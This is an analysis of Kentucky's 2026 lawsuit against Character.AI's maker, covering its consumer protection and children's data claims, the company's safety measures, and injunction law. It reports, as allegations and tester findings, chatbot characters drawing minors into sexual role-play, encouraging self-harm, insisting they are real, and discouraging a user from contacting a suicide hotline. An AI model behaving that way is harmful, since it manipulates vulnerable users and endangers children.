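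I find this mechanism plausible, but that is not the same as measuring its effect. The November review is also weaker evidence against Character.AI than its place in the complaint suggests. One quoted passage warns that teenagers may trust a chatbot's mental health advice because the chatbot is good at homework, which sounds more like ChatGPT than a service built for role-play.

Better evidence would be hard to get, because researchers could not ethically assign 13-year-olds at random to a product they suspect of encouraging suicide. They could use the company's change of policy as a partial substitute for such an experiment. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would first limit the time minors could spend on the app and then end their open-ended chat by 25 November. Researchers could compare heavy and light users before and after those weeks, but they would have to allow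 for teenagers who moved to another chatbot, lied about their age, or were upset at losing a character they had grown attached to.

### Which legal claims depend on which answer?

The gaps in this research matter much more to some claims than to others.

| Type of claim | Can it produce harmful replies? | How often? | Does use cause later harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Count I) | Central to claims about safety | Helps show that an assurance was misleading | Not essential |
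| Unfairness (Count I) | Important | Important | The state pleads harm, but exposure itself may count |
| Children's data (Counts II–IV) | Largely irrelevant | Largely irrelevant | Largely irrelevant |
| Unjust enrichment (Count V) | Depends on which conduct the state proves | Same | Not essential |
| A family's injury or death claim | Important | Useful background | Essential, for that particular child |

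For the deception claim, the tests by ParentsTogether Action may be nearly as useful as a clinical trial. Kentucky quotes a 2024 page where the company wrote that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and a few transcripts can show that it did. The company can reply that "should never" describes an aim rather than a guarantee, and that tests from 2025 do not show how the product behaved a year earlier.

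The unfairness claim is harder, because Kentucky has alleged that the company caused "substantial harm to minors and families within the Commonwealth". The state may not need to prove that anyone became ill. If a chatbot draws a 13-year-old into sexual role-play, a court could treat the experience itself as the harm, much as it would if an adult had done the same. The state would then need to show roughly how often this happened, and surveys of general AI use cannot show that.

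A family suing over a death needs more than studies, because even a perfect study showing that companion chatbots raise the risk of self-harm would establish only that they can cause it. The family would also have to persuade a jury that the chatbot contributed to their child's death, using the chat history, medical records and the accounts of people who knew the child.

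## How does the consumer protection claim work?

Count I concerns how Character Technologies treated the public, so it does not depend on what happened to any one child. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) accuses the company and its founders of presenting Character.AI as "safe, age-appropriate, and responsibly moderated" while knowing that harmful chats with minors were widespread. It also accuses them of hiding the risks and treating consumers unfairly.

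A smaller part of Count I concerns using customers' data to train the model without their consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit mentioned only that part when it summarised the consumer protection claim. But most of the facts behind Count I are about safety, and so are the statements the state calls misleading.

### What the Act prohibits

The central provision of the Consumer Protection Act, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.170 Unlawful acts* (2023), bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce. It provides that "unfair shall be construed to mean unconscionable" but does not define the other three words.

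A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people about what they are getting. Selling tap water as an acne cure is deceptive, even if the water does no harm. A practice is unfair if it treats people intolerably, whatever the seller told them. For example, a shop that sells whiskey to 13-year-olds is acting unfairly even if it has an honest sign and deceives nobody.

Kentucky pleads both deception and unconscionable conduct, and either claim can survive if the other fails. For example, if a judge finds Character.AI's assurances too vague to mislead anybody, the state can still argue that exposing a 12-year-old to sexual role-play was unconscionable.

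### What the attorney general must prove

To win an injunction, Coleman has to prove that the defendants used, are using or are about to use an unlawful practice. To win a civil penalty, he also has to prove that the violation was willful.

Private buyers have more to prove. Ezel's *Consumer Protection UDAP Demand Letter*, a legal template, quotes KRS 367.220 as covering people who buy or lease something mainly for personal, family or household use and lose money or property because of an unlawful practice.

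| | Attorney general: injunction | Attorney general: penalty | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or lease | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Financial or property loss | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Willful conduct | Not needed | Needed | Not mentioned in the text |
| Practice that has not started yet | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Most Character.AI users would struggle to meet the test for a private lawsuit, because the app is free. A subscriber such as Sewell Setzer could claim the $9.99 monthly fee as a loss, but psychological harm is not a loss of money or property in the ordinary sense. The attorney general can act for both free users and subscribers. Since April 2026, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *367.990 Penalties* has expressly stated that he does not need to prove actual injury to obtain a penalty.

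### What happened in a similar Kentucky case

The best guide to how a Kentucky court might treat Count I is a case about a career college's website. National, a college with six campuses in the state, advertised the share of its graduates who had jobs. The figure included graduates working outside their field, so it was usually much higher than the placement rate National reported to its accreditor. For about three years, the website did not explain the difference. The attorney general sued, and in *American National University of Kentucky, Inc. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (Maze, 2019), the Court of Appeals upheld the finding that National had willfully broken the Act.

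Several parts of the decision help Kentucky against Character Technologies:

- The state does not have to show that anybody was actually deceived. Maze relied on an earlier case, *Telcom Directories* (1991), for this rule.
- It does not have to show that the company meant to deceive. A violation can be willful if it involves "inexcusable carelessness".
- It only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. National had asked for the stricter standard that Kentucky uses for fraud.

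National's figure may have been arithmetically correct, but it was misleading because readers could not tell what it measured. Character Technologies could therefore be held liable for a statement that was literally true.

The trial court also distinguished National's conduct before and after February 2011, when the college added an explanation of how it had calculated the figure. The court found that the updated page still broke the Act, but no longer willfully. Character Technologies could hope for a similar finding for the period after it strengthened its disclaimers in late 2024. It would have a harder time than National, however, because by then families had sued it and it knew much more about the alleged harm.

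### What the company said, and what it allegedly knew

The state lists statements from January 2023 to October 2025. Shazeer made the first, the next two appeared on the company's website, and the state attributes the rest to Karandeep Anand, a later chief executive.

| Date | Statement | What the company allegedly knew by then | Promise or sales talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Character.AI will be "super super helpful" to lonely or depressed people. | Google had declined to release a similar model because of safety concerns. | A prediction, but about a real benefit |
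| Early 2024 | The company takes "safety seriously", and its product "should never produce" responses likely to cause harm. | The same, plus anything in its own chat records. | The first part is vague; the second could be a promise |
| Early 2024 | The company will not allow a list of harmful content. | The same. | A rule that may imply enforcement |
| July 2025 | Work to keep the platform safe, especially for young users, continues. | Families had sued, outside testers had found harmful chats, and users had complained. | Mostly a statement of effort |
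| August 2025 | The goal is "a safe environment for all", and staff will moderate the new community feed. | The same. | A goal, plus a factual claim about the feed |
| October 2025 | The company needs to "keep building the safest AI platform on the planet". | The same, plus three more family lawsuits. | A goal with a boast attached |

The state has much better evidence of knowledge for the later statements than for the earlier ones. For the first two years, it relies heavily on the founders' time at Google, where they worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies had "concerns around launching products that can say anything". This remark is useful evidence that he understood the general risk, but it does not show that he knew Character.AI was encouraging children to hurt themselves.

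The state also gives inconsistent dates for the company's founding. It says the founders left Google after a controversy over LaMDA in June 2022 and immediately founded the company, but elsewhere it correctly dates the company to 2021. The mistake undermines the story that the founders heard Google's concerns about that episode and left to release the technology anyway. It does not defeat the argument, though, because Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, after the controversy.

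The company could hardly deny knowing about the alleged danger after Garcia sued in October 2024. More lawsuits followed, as did the March 2025 report to its help centre. But the statements Kentucky quotes from 2025 are mostly goals, and the website's more specific promise dates from early 2024, before any of these events.

Kentucky could close this gap by showing that the promise stayed on the website. The state cites an archived copy from 24 February 2024, but the January version of the complaint does not show when the company removed or changed the page. If the promise was still there when the company received the March 2025 report, the company was repeating it after a direct warning. Internal complaints from 2023 or early 2024 would also help.

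Other attorneys general have adopted Kentucky's broad account. According to Bot Mutiny, they said in their October 2026 bankruptcy notice that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". But in Kentucky's complaint, "harmless" is the state's own description, and the company's quoted slogan is only that people can "connect, learn, and tell stories".

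### From one sentence to a violation

The strongest candidate for a broken promise is the website's statement that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky would need a five-step argument to show a willful violation based on that statement.

1. **The company made the statement in trade or commerce.** It appeared in the Safety Center on the company's support site, at a time when the company was selling subscriptions. This should be easy to prove.

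2. **A reasonable parent could take it as an assurance about the product.** "Should" is ambiguous. "The bus should be here by six" tells people what to expect, while "children should never play with matches" sets a standard that children often break. The surrounding text favours the company, because it describes safety as a "north star" for future development. But a parent checking whether an app was suitable might reasonably conclude that harmful replies would be very rare.

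3. **The assurance was misleading.** Juliana Peralta's chats in 2023, if authentic, show that the product had already produced sexual replies to a 13-year-old. If the court reads the sentence as a goal, Kentucky could instead try to show that the company was not seriously pursuing it. For that, internal records on how much the company spent on safety would be better evidence than another alarming transcript.

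4. **The assurance mattered.** Kentucky says the company's statements were material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Few parents would regard the risk of sexual or suicidal conversations as a minor detail when choosing an app for a child. At this point, the state would have a violation and could ask for an injunction.

5. **The company was at least inexcusably careless.** Kentucky needs this for a penalty. It would have to show what employees knew about harmful replies while the page was online, and whether anybody checked that the sentence was true before publishing it.

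The second step is the easiest to challenge. A judge could decide that no sensible reader would expect a chatbot to be perfect, or could let a jury decide what parents would have understood.

### Which statements are promises?

Courts generally allow companies some vague praise, often called puffery, because reasonable buyers do not rely on it. "We take safety seriously" is close to pure puffery because nobody could test it the way a court tested National's employment rate. Anand's ambition to build the safest AI platform is similar. The complaint gives no source for that quotation.

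Shazeer's claim about lonely and depressed people has more substance, since researchers can study whether a chatbot helps them. But he made it on a technology podcast, as a prediction of what the product would do. In the same interview, he compared his field to alchemy and described the approach as trying something to see what happens. Anyone who heard the whole interview would have had a fairly clear warning that the technology was experimental.

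The August 2025 statement about moderation is a claim of fact, because the company either assigned staff to moderate the community feed or did not. But the feed was a new social feature, separate from private chats, and Kentucky does not point to evidence that the company left it unmoderated.

The company's statement to *60 Minutes* that it had "always prioritized safety for all users" may be a better target than any of Anand's statements. The word "always" makes it a claim about the company's history, and emails and budgets could show that claim to be false. Kentucky calls the statement deceptive but leaves it out of its main list.

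None of the listed quotations is a direct claim that Character.AI is suitable for children. The state will probably argue that, together, the statements would give parents that impression. This is a reasonable way to judge advertising, but the state would have to explain how an ordinary parent came across a podcast, a support page and several business interviews.

The state does not name a Kentucky parent who saw any of these statements. Under *Telcom Directories*, it does not have to show that the company fooled a particular parent, but a statement's audience still affects whether it was likely to mislead consumers. The January complaint does not quote a sign-up screen or an app store age rating, either of which would be better evidence because a parent might see it before letting a child use the app.

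### Does a ban on harmful content promise its absence?

Kentucky also relies on a list of content that it says the company "promised that it would not allow", including pornography, bullying, material that glorifies self-harm, and the sexual exploitation of minors.

A rule against something does not usually guarantee that it will never happen. A swimming pool that bans running has not promised that nobody will run. Some items on the company's list also look like rules for users, such as the ban on trying to buy or sell illegal drugs, which makes more sense for a person than for a fictional character.

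The consumer protection claim is stronger when Character.AI's own software breaks the company's rules than when users do. If the model regularly wrote the kind of material that the company said it would not allow, the list of banned content misled readers about the service. Kentucky would still need evidence that this happened more than occasionally, or that the company made little effort to enforce its rules.

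### What the company left out

The state's second theory of deception is that Character Technologies never told Kentucky consumers about eight problems with the product. This theory avoids the question of which parents read which web page, because if the company should have given a warning at sign-up, no Kentucky user received it.

| Alleged omission | What the company allegedly knew | Main difficulty for the state |
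|---|---|---|
| Characters would insist they were real. | Its own help page said they were good at pretending to be real. | Every chat carried a notice that the character was not real. |
| Characters would manipulate and isolate users. | The founders had seen how human-like a chatbot could seem. | Manipulation is hard to define. |
| Chats could become sexual or abusive. | The model had learned from vast, unfiltered internet data. | General knowledge of a risk does not show how common it was. |
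| Chats could encourage suicide or self-harm. | Garcia sued in 2024, and a user reported such a chat in March 2025. | Evidence from before the first lawsuit is thinner. |
| Chats could encourage eating disorders. | A reporter publicised a pro-anorexia character in November 2024. | The same. |
| Chats could encourage drug and alcohol use. | Outside testers reported drug-related chats in 2025. | The public complaint cites no earlier internal warning. |
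| The age check was ineffective. | The company designed the sign-up process. | Anyone signing up could see that it asked only for a birth date. |
| Parental controls were largely ineffective. | The press showed in March 2025 how easily children could avoid them. | The company called the tool a "first step" and described its limits. |

National's case supports the state most clearly where Character Technologies told users only part of the truth. The college published a number without the explanation readers needed to understand it. Similarly, Character Technologies told users that characters were not real but allegedly did not warn them that a character might insist that it was.

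A claim that a company hid something is weaker if customers could see it for themselves. Any parent who helped a child create an account would have noticed that nobody checked the birth date. But parents could not see how many users had reported sexual chats, or how often the filters failed. Kentucky alleges that the company had data on risks and kept it from the public. If the company's records contain such data, this is probably the state's best omission claim.

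The company could argue that the dangers were public knowledge once newspapers had covered the lawsuits. That defence would be awkward if it was still reassuring people about safety, and many parents had presumably never heard of Character.AI until they found it on a child's phone.

### Could the design itself be unfair?

Kentucky can base its unfairness claim on the alleged design faults rather than the company's advertising. It also calls the use of children's data unfair, both in this claim and in Count II.

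The word "unconscionable" makes the claim difficult because Kentucky judges normally apply it to contracts. In *Conseco Finance v. Wilder* (2001), the Court of Appeals said the doctrine protects people against oppressive, one-sided terms that take them by surprise, not against ordinary bad bargains. That definition does not fit a free chatbot very well, because the alleged harm comes from using the product rather than from the terms of the deal.

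Kentucky therefore uses broader language. It calls the practices "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", a phrase the Federal Trade Commission used in 1964 when it regulated cigarette advertising. It also says that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, which is part of the current federal test for unfairness. Character Technologies can object that Kentucky's legislature chose a narrower word. The state can respond by citing *Stevens v. Motorists Mutual* (1988), where the Kentucky Supreme Court said the Act should have the "broadest application".

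The state also says the company's conduct violated public policy. The Kentucky laws it cites are the privacy statutes from its other counts, which do little to show that sexual or suicidal chats are unconscionable. The state has left itself room to cite other laws, and it probably should. Laws against sexually exploiting children would be a much more natural source of public policy.

*Keaton v. G.C. Williams Funeral Home* (2013) could also help the company. A family sued after a funeral home buried their mother in the wrong plot, and the court held that the Act does not cover "simple incompetent performance of contractual duties" unless the conduct was intentional or grossly negligent. Character Technologies could argue that its filters were, at worst, incompetent. Maze refused to apply *Keaton* to misleading advertising, so *Keaton* poses little threat to the deception claim, but the reasoning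 in Maze does not clearly protect a claim about the product's design.

Kentucky's best answer is that executives made a deliberate choice to keep a romantic chatbot open to 13-year-olds after repeated warnings, whereas a bad filter might only show an engineer's incompetence. The user reports from 2025 are therefore relevant to unfairness as well as willfulness.

### Why call the product "defective" without suing over a defect?

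Kentucky uses other product liability language besides the word "defective". In Count IV, on privacy, the state says that "prudent designers" would have foreseen the dangers, which resembles the test Kentucky courts use to decide whether a product was badly designed.

The state probably left out a product liability count because Kentucky's product liability statute covers claims for personal injury, death or property damage, and the state itself has not suffered a bodily injury. A child's family would ordinarily have to bring that claim.

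By relying on consumer law, Kentucky avoids disputes over each child's medical history and over whether software counts as a product, but it can still use the evidence of bad design. Other states could use the same approach without waiting for new AI laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) presented the case as a possible model.

Proving that a product is defective is not enough to win a consumer protection claim. Selling a dangerous product may not be deceptive if the company warns users accurately, and careless design may not be unconscionable.

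The choice between deception and unfairness could affect what the company has to change. Kentucky says it wants the defendants to "durably fix" the product. If the state wins only on deception, the company could argue that it can comply by removing its safety claims and adding a blunt warning. The state would have a much better argument for an order changing how the chatbot treats children if it also proved that the design was unfair.

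## What had Character.AI changed before it was sued, and was it enough?

By the time Kentucky sued, Character Technologies had already stopped offering open-ended chat to users it identified as minors, probably the biggest change for children that the state could have asked a court to order. The company had also spent a year adding smaller protections, and outside testers had found serious gaps in several of them. These changes don't undo any earlier violation, but they let the company argue that the court no longer needs to issue an injunction.

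### October 2024: a pop-up, a disclaimer and a timer

On the day Megan Garcia sued, the company announced a pop-up that directs users to a prevention line when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. It also revised the notice in every chat that the character is not a real person, and began notifying users who had spent an hour in one session. The Kentucky Attorney General says the company also adjusted its models to make suggestive replies to minors less likely and improved its detection of user messages that broke its rules.

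The pop-up did not work reliably at first. Reporters at Futurism tried several characters devoted to suicide and found that it rarely appeared, even when they said urgently and explicitly that they intended to kill themselves. Little had changed weeks later. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one character took offence when the reporters wanted human help and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. A few tests can't establish a failure rate, but an explicit statement of suicidal intent should be the easiest case for a tool that looks for particular phrases.

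The pop-up or the model may have improved by April 2025, when Common Sense Media found that the chatbot usually responded appropriately to obvious signs of danger. But the same testers stopped noticing the disclaimer. The one-hour notice was also mild, since it told users how long they had been chatting but did not end the session.

Kentucky says the October measures were neither sufficient nor "industry standard measures (even at a low bar)". The claim that they were insufficient is much easier to defend than the claim that they fell below an industry standard, because Kentucky doesn't identify the standard and other companies' chatbots have failed similar tests.

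### December 2024: a separate model for teenagers

On 12 December 2024, three days after two families sued in Texas, the company announced a separate model for users under 18. It said it had developed the model within the past month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), so the work probably began after Garcia's suit but before the Texas one.

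The company tried to make the teenage version safer by steering the model away from sensitive replies. It also used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable, to catch bad replies that the model still produced. According to the company's guidelines, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the under-18 model has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the adult one. The same character could therefore answer a teenager and an adult differently.

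The company also said it would stop minors from creating public characters and limit them to characters that its trust and safety team had reviewed. This should have removed the most obviously unsuitable characters. But a reviewer can only read a character's definition and try a few conversations, so they cannot foresee everything the model will write after an hour of role-play.

ParentsTogether Action's 2025 study is the best test of these measures because its researchers used accounts registered to minors, and they still encountered sexual role-play. Either the company had approved characters that behaved this way, or its review had not covered every character that minors could reach.

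The December measures also depended on users giving their real age. A spokesperson told CBS News that the site had tools to stop people who failed the age check from trying again, but those tools would not stop a child who gave a false birth date the first time.

### March 2025: Parental Insights

Kentucky's main objection to Parental Insights is that parents could see how long a child spent with each character but not what the character wrote, so they could not step in when a chat became harmful.

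A report that a child spent 40 minutes a day with a video game character would look the same whether they were discussing the game or a suicide plan. The company could have alerted parents to signs of suicide risk without showing them full transcripts. Withholding the transcripts is defensible, since a teenager might be confiding about abuse at home.

Reporters found within days that children could easily avoid the tool. It could still help a parent whose child left it on, because learning that the child spends several hours a day with one character might prompt a useful conversation.

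### October 2025: an end to open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more "conservative" than its competitors' approach, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The outlet expected about 10% of the company's 20 million users to leave.

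Character.AI's earlier measures were aimed at harmful replies, but in the announcement the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long, intimate conversations can themselves be harmful, better filters will not fully solve the problem.

The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns. He called the policy "the right thing to do" given unanswered questions about long-term effects, according to a Mashable interview reproduced by CCStartup.

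Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban overall but warned that children who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The shrinking daily limit gave children just under four weeks to adjust.

Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the company followed through and began cutting off minors' access to its chatbots in late November. Minors could still generate images, with safety limits, and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A child who had received harmful messages could presumably reread them.

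### Is Stories a safer replacement?

Minors also gained Stories, a feature that lets users pick characters and set up a scenario for them to act out. Kentucky alleges that minors can use Stories to create scenes with violence and "explicit and romantic relationships". The January complaint gives no example or source for this and cites no outside test of the feature.

Stories seems less likely than open-ended chat to make a child feel that a character loves them, because the characters mainly interact with each other. That should reduce the risk of the kind of attachment that Sewell Setzer's and Juliana Peralta's families describe. The format does much less to prevent exposure to sexual or violent material, which depends on the filters. Someone could test the state's allegation by registering accounts as minors and reporting how often Stories produced such material.

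### How does the age check work?

The company built its own model to estimate users' ages. The model considers which types of character a person chooses, along with other data from the site and from third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, adds that the company also uses login information and activity on the platform. The process has up to three steps:

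1. The model estimates whether the user is an adult. Anyone it classifies as 18 or older can carry on without doing anything.
2. A user whom the model flags as a minor can dispute the result by taking a selfie.
3. If the selfie check fails, Persona, an outside identity-checking company, asks for a government ID. Persona deletes the ID after a week, and Character Technologies says it never sees it.

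The selfie and ID checks can correct a mistake about an adult, but a child whom the model mistakes for an adult never reaches them. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on the model's first estimate.

Character Technologies does not appear to have published any error rates for the model. The most important figure would be the share of children registered with adult birth dates whom the model misses. For example, if 500,000 minors had registered as adults and the model caught 90% of them, 50,000 would still have open-ended chat. The company could catch more by flagging users on weaker evidence, but it would also flag more adults, some of whom would leave instead of sending a selfie. A company short of money therefore has a reason to flag too few users.

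Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported both questions about the age checks and praise from child safety advocates the day after the announcement. The checks were also introduced gradually. PiunikaWeb (2025) later reported that, around the November deadline, they were limited to the United States and some American adults had never seen a prompt. That doesn't prove the system was failing, since adults whom the model classified correctly would not see a prompt.

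Kentucky says the announcement suggests the company did not know which of its users were minors. That is only partly fair, because over two million of them had declared their ages to the company. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a study on Georgetown Law's website, identified five age-related practices on Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI, including self-declared ages and age-related data in network traffic. Kentucky could use such evidence to ask why the company waited until late 2025 to look beyond birth dates.

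The state has less evidence that the new checks fail. It sued only six weeks after the ban's deadline, and its lawyers last visited most of the cited web pages before that deadline. *60 Minutes* got past the age check after the October announcement, but one test cannot show how many children do the same.

### What changed during 2026?

Public evidence from 2026 mostly shows Character.AI keeping its 2025 restrictions, with little sign of another change on that scale. In guidance from around May, Australia's eSafety Commissioner still listed the ban on open-ended chat and a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. The regulator warned that young people could still come across unsuitable content, partly because anyone can create a chatbot.

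Oberoi credits Character.AI with tools for self-harm and crisis intervention but doesn't say when the company introduced them or whether he tested the app on a minor's account. The features still matter because, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), the company plans to keep operating while it looks for a buyer.

### How has the company answered Kentucky?

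Character Technologies has said little publicly about the lawsuit beyond general assurances about safety. Its most specific argument is that it went much further than the law requires when it withdrew open-ended chat from minors. This may well be true of laws written specifically for chatbots, but it doesn't answer Kentucky's case. The Consumer Protection Act doesn't list features a chatbot must have, and a company can exceed every technical requirement and still mislead parents. The change also came in November 2025, after most of the alleged harm.

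### Does stopping a practice end the case?

Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act covers anyone who "has used" an unlawful practice, so the state can seek penalties for earlier willful violations even if Character.AI is now perfectly safe. The company's safety changes may still help it by giving some violations an end date, and a judge might see them as a sign of good faith.

Courts generally don't let a plaintiff like Kentucky use a company's later safety improvements to prove it was at fault, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But if Character.AI claimed that an earlier ban would have been impractical, the state could probably use the 2025 ban to show otherwise.

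An injunction is different because it is meant to prevent future violations. The leading federal case is *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), in which the government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies. The Supreme Court held that his resignation from the boards did not end the case, because he would otherwise be free to do the same thing again. But it also upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, since the government had to show a real danger that he would.

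The decision does not bind Judge Shepherd on Kentucky law, and the state can argue from the words "has used" that past conduct alone is enough for an injunction. He would presumably still want to know what an order would achieve. *Grant* suggests considering whether the company sincerely intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped the conduct, and how serious the earlier violations were.

The company has a decent argument that it was sincere. Anand said the ban would stand whatever the backlash from users, and it was still in place when the states filed their bankruptcy notice nearly a year later. To show that its measures work, the company would need to produce the missing error rates. If the state proves that executives ignored repeated warnings about children, the seriousness of the past violations would also favour an order.

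### Why does it matter that the measures are voluntary?

Kentucky calls Character.AI's measures "late, vague, and voluntary" and says the company can reverse them at any time. Bot Mutiny reported that the states made the same point in October 2026 and added that a buyer could reverse them too. Despite Anand's assurance, a new owner could still want the lost teenage users back.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a similar argument about the whole industry. The group says large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. That is a reason to be sceptical of voluntary promises, but not evidence that Character Technologies plans to break this one.

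An injunction would make it much riskier for Character.AI to reopen chat to minors, because Kentucky law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation of an injunction. Without one, the state would have to prove a new violation of the Act, which might take years. If the company already intends to keep its ban, it could argue that an order is pointless, but following the ban would then require nothing extra of it.

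A binding settlement could have given the states similar protection. They told the bankruptcy court that they had worked with the company on terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed. The disagreement may have been about something other than the ban, such as privacy or chatbots posing as doctors.

If Character.AI can show that its age checks work, Judge Shepherd might reasonably decide that he doesn't need to order it to keep minors out of open-ended chat. He would have less reason to refuse an order covering Stories or misleading safety claims, because the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors doesn't address either.

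## How do the children's data claims work?

Counts II, III and IV concern what children typed into Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies kept children's conversations, used them to train its model and made money from the result, all without parental consent. The company could lose on these counts even if every chatbot reply had been harmless. In its public statements about the lawsuit, it has discussed safety rather than data.

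The counts overlap heavily, but only Count III relies on a law with a specific rule for children under 13.

### How a child's message could become revenue

Suppose an 11-year-old tells an "older sister" character that she can't sleep because her parents are separating. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, a message like hers would pass through five steps:

1. The character encourages her to confide. The state alleges that the company modelled its characters on friendship, empathy and trust, which led children to reveal their names, ages, preferences, feelings and details of their health.
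2. The company stores the conversation, along with the age she declared and figures on her sessions.
3. The company analyses these records, including "behavioral cues, and emotional disclosures", to study how people use the product and to personalise it.
4. The company fine-tunes its model on users' conversations.
5. The company earns subscription revenue from the improved product.

Fine-tuning is further training on selected text for a model that already writes fluently. A program compares the model's predictions with the words that came next in each example, then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make those words more likely. If the company picked its longest conversations as examples, the model would learn to write replies that keep people talking. Deleting the girl's message afterwards would not reverse those adjustments.

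The company can hardly dispute that it stores chats, because characters use earlier messages to write replies and users can reopen old conversations. According to Bot Mutiny, the states said in their October 2026 bankruptcy notice that the company also holds the content of audio calls, device identifiers and subscribers' payment details.

There is much less public evidence on fine-tuning. The January complaint does not quote a training record, give a date or estimate how many chats the company used. It also does not show that the training data included chats from children's accounts. Kentucky accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data", apparently meaning that the company collected chats for one purpose and later used them for another. To prove that, Kentucky would need the privacy policy in force when each group of users wrote their messages, and the company's records of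 what it trained on and when.

The company might answer that its policy disclosed the training, or that it removed names first. But an 11-year-old clicking past a policy doesn't mean a parent agreed to it. Removing names may not do much to hide a child's identity either. The states argue that a chat history can contain enough detail about someone's life to identify them, which makes "traditional methods of deidentification impossible in such cases". For example, a child might mention her school, her brother's name and her football team, which together would greatly narrow down who she is.

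### What COPPA requires

Kentucky's privacy law takes its rule for children from COPPA, the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Under COPPA, an online service must notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. It must use a method that gives it good reason to believe an adult is responding, such as a signed form, a card payment or a check of the parent's ID, so a box that the child ticks does not count.

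Besides requiring consent, the law lets parents ask to see what the service has collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The service must also protect the information and keep it no longer than it reasonably needs to.

COPPA applies in two situations. A service directed to children has to comply for its young users even if it never asks their ages. A general-audience service has to comply when it has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13, but it does not have to investigate everyone who claims to be older. The second rule helps a company that asked for a birth date and relied on the answer.

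Federal regulators have already treated training on children's data as a COPPA problem. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and used them to improve its speech recognition. Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on whether the training itself was unlawful, but the facts resemble Kentucky's allegations fairly closely.

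COPPA lets a state attorney general sue on behalf of residents, but only in federal court. Kentucky sued in state court, so it uses COPPA only as a standard for its claims under Kentucky law. Character Technologies may separately argue that COPPA overrides such state claims.

### Does the Consumer Data Protection Act cover Character Technologies?

The Consumer Data Protection Act applies to businesses that operate in Kentucky or aim products at its residents, if they handle enough people's data. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to consumer data privacy*, a 2025 amendment, restates the two thresholds. In a calendar year, a business must control or process the personal data of at least:

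- 100,000 consumers, or
- 25,000 consumers, while earning more than half of its gross revenue from selling personal data.

A consumer here means a Kentucky resident acting as a private individual. The complaint does not say which threshold the company meets. Coleman's public estimate that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians actively use Character.AI would fall short of the first. The company also seems unlikely to meet the second, because the state describes a business that sells subscriptions and licenses its technology.

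Kentucky can probably still meet the first threshold, because the Act's definition of processing includes storage. A person who tried the app in 2023 and then stopped using it still counts if the company keeps their data. Kentucky has about 1.35% of the US population, so its share of the company's 21.6 million US accounts would be roughly 290,000. Those accounts should represent well over 100,000 people, unless the average user opened nearly three accounts or the company has deleted a lot of old data. The state could replace this estimate with a count of accounts by location, if the company's records allow one.

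### What are the rules for a child's data?

The Act gives extra protection to "sensitive data". *Summary Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA, lists the main categories, which include data indicating a person's sexual orientation or a mental or physical health diagnosis, precise location data, and any personal data "collected from a known child". The last category is so broad that if the company knows a user is 11, even her favourite colour is sensitive data once it is linked to her account.

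Under KRS 367.3617, a company needs the consumer's own consent to process most sensitive data. For data from a known child, it must instead "process the data in accordance with" COPPA. Under KRS 367.3613, a company that follows COPPA's rules on verifiable parental consent has met any parental consent duty under the Act. Justia's *2025 Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2025) gives that section a heading that refers to compliance with federal children's privacy law.

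A child, for this purpose, is someone under 13. In Count III, Kentucky objects more broadly to the processing of "minors' personal data without obtaining verifiable parental consent", which would include the data of 16-year-olds. Neither of the children whose deaths feature heavily in the complaint would clearly have fit the under-13 definition. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI at 14, and Juliana Peralta was 13 when she died.

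Teenagers get some protection from the other categories. If a 15-year-old tells a character that a doctor has diagnosed her with depression, the company needs consent to process that information. It is less clear that "I've been sad all week" counts as data indicating a diagnosis. The Act requires the consumer's consent rather than a parent's, so the teenager's own agreement might be enough. Kentucky does not develop an argument from these categories in Count III, although it may apply to many more Character.AI users than the rule for under-13s.

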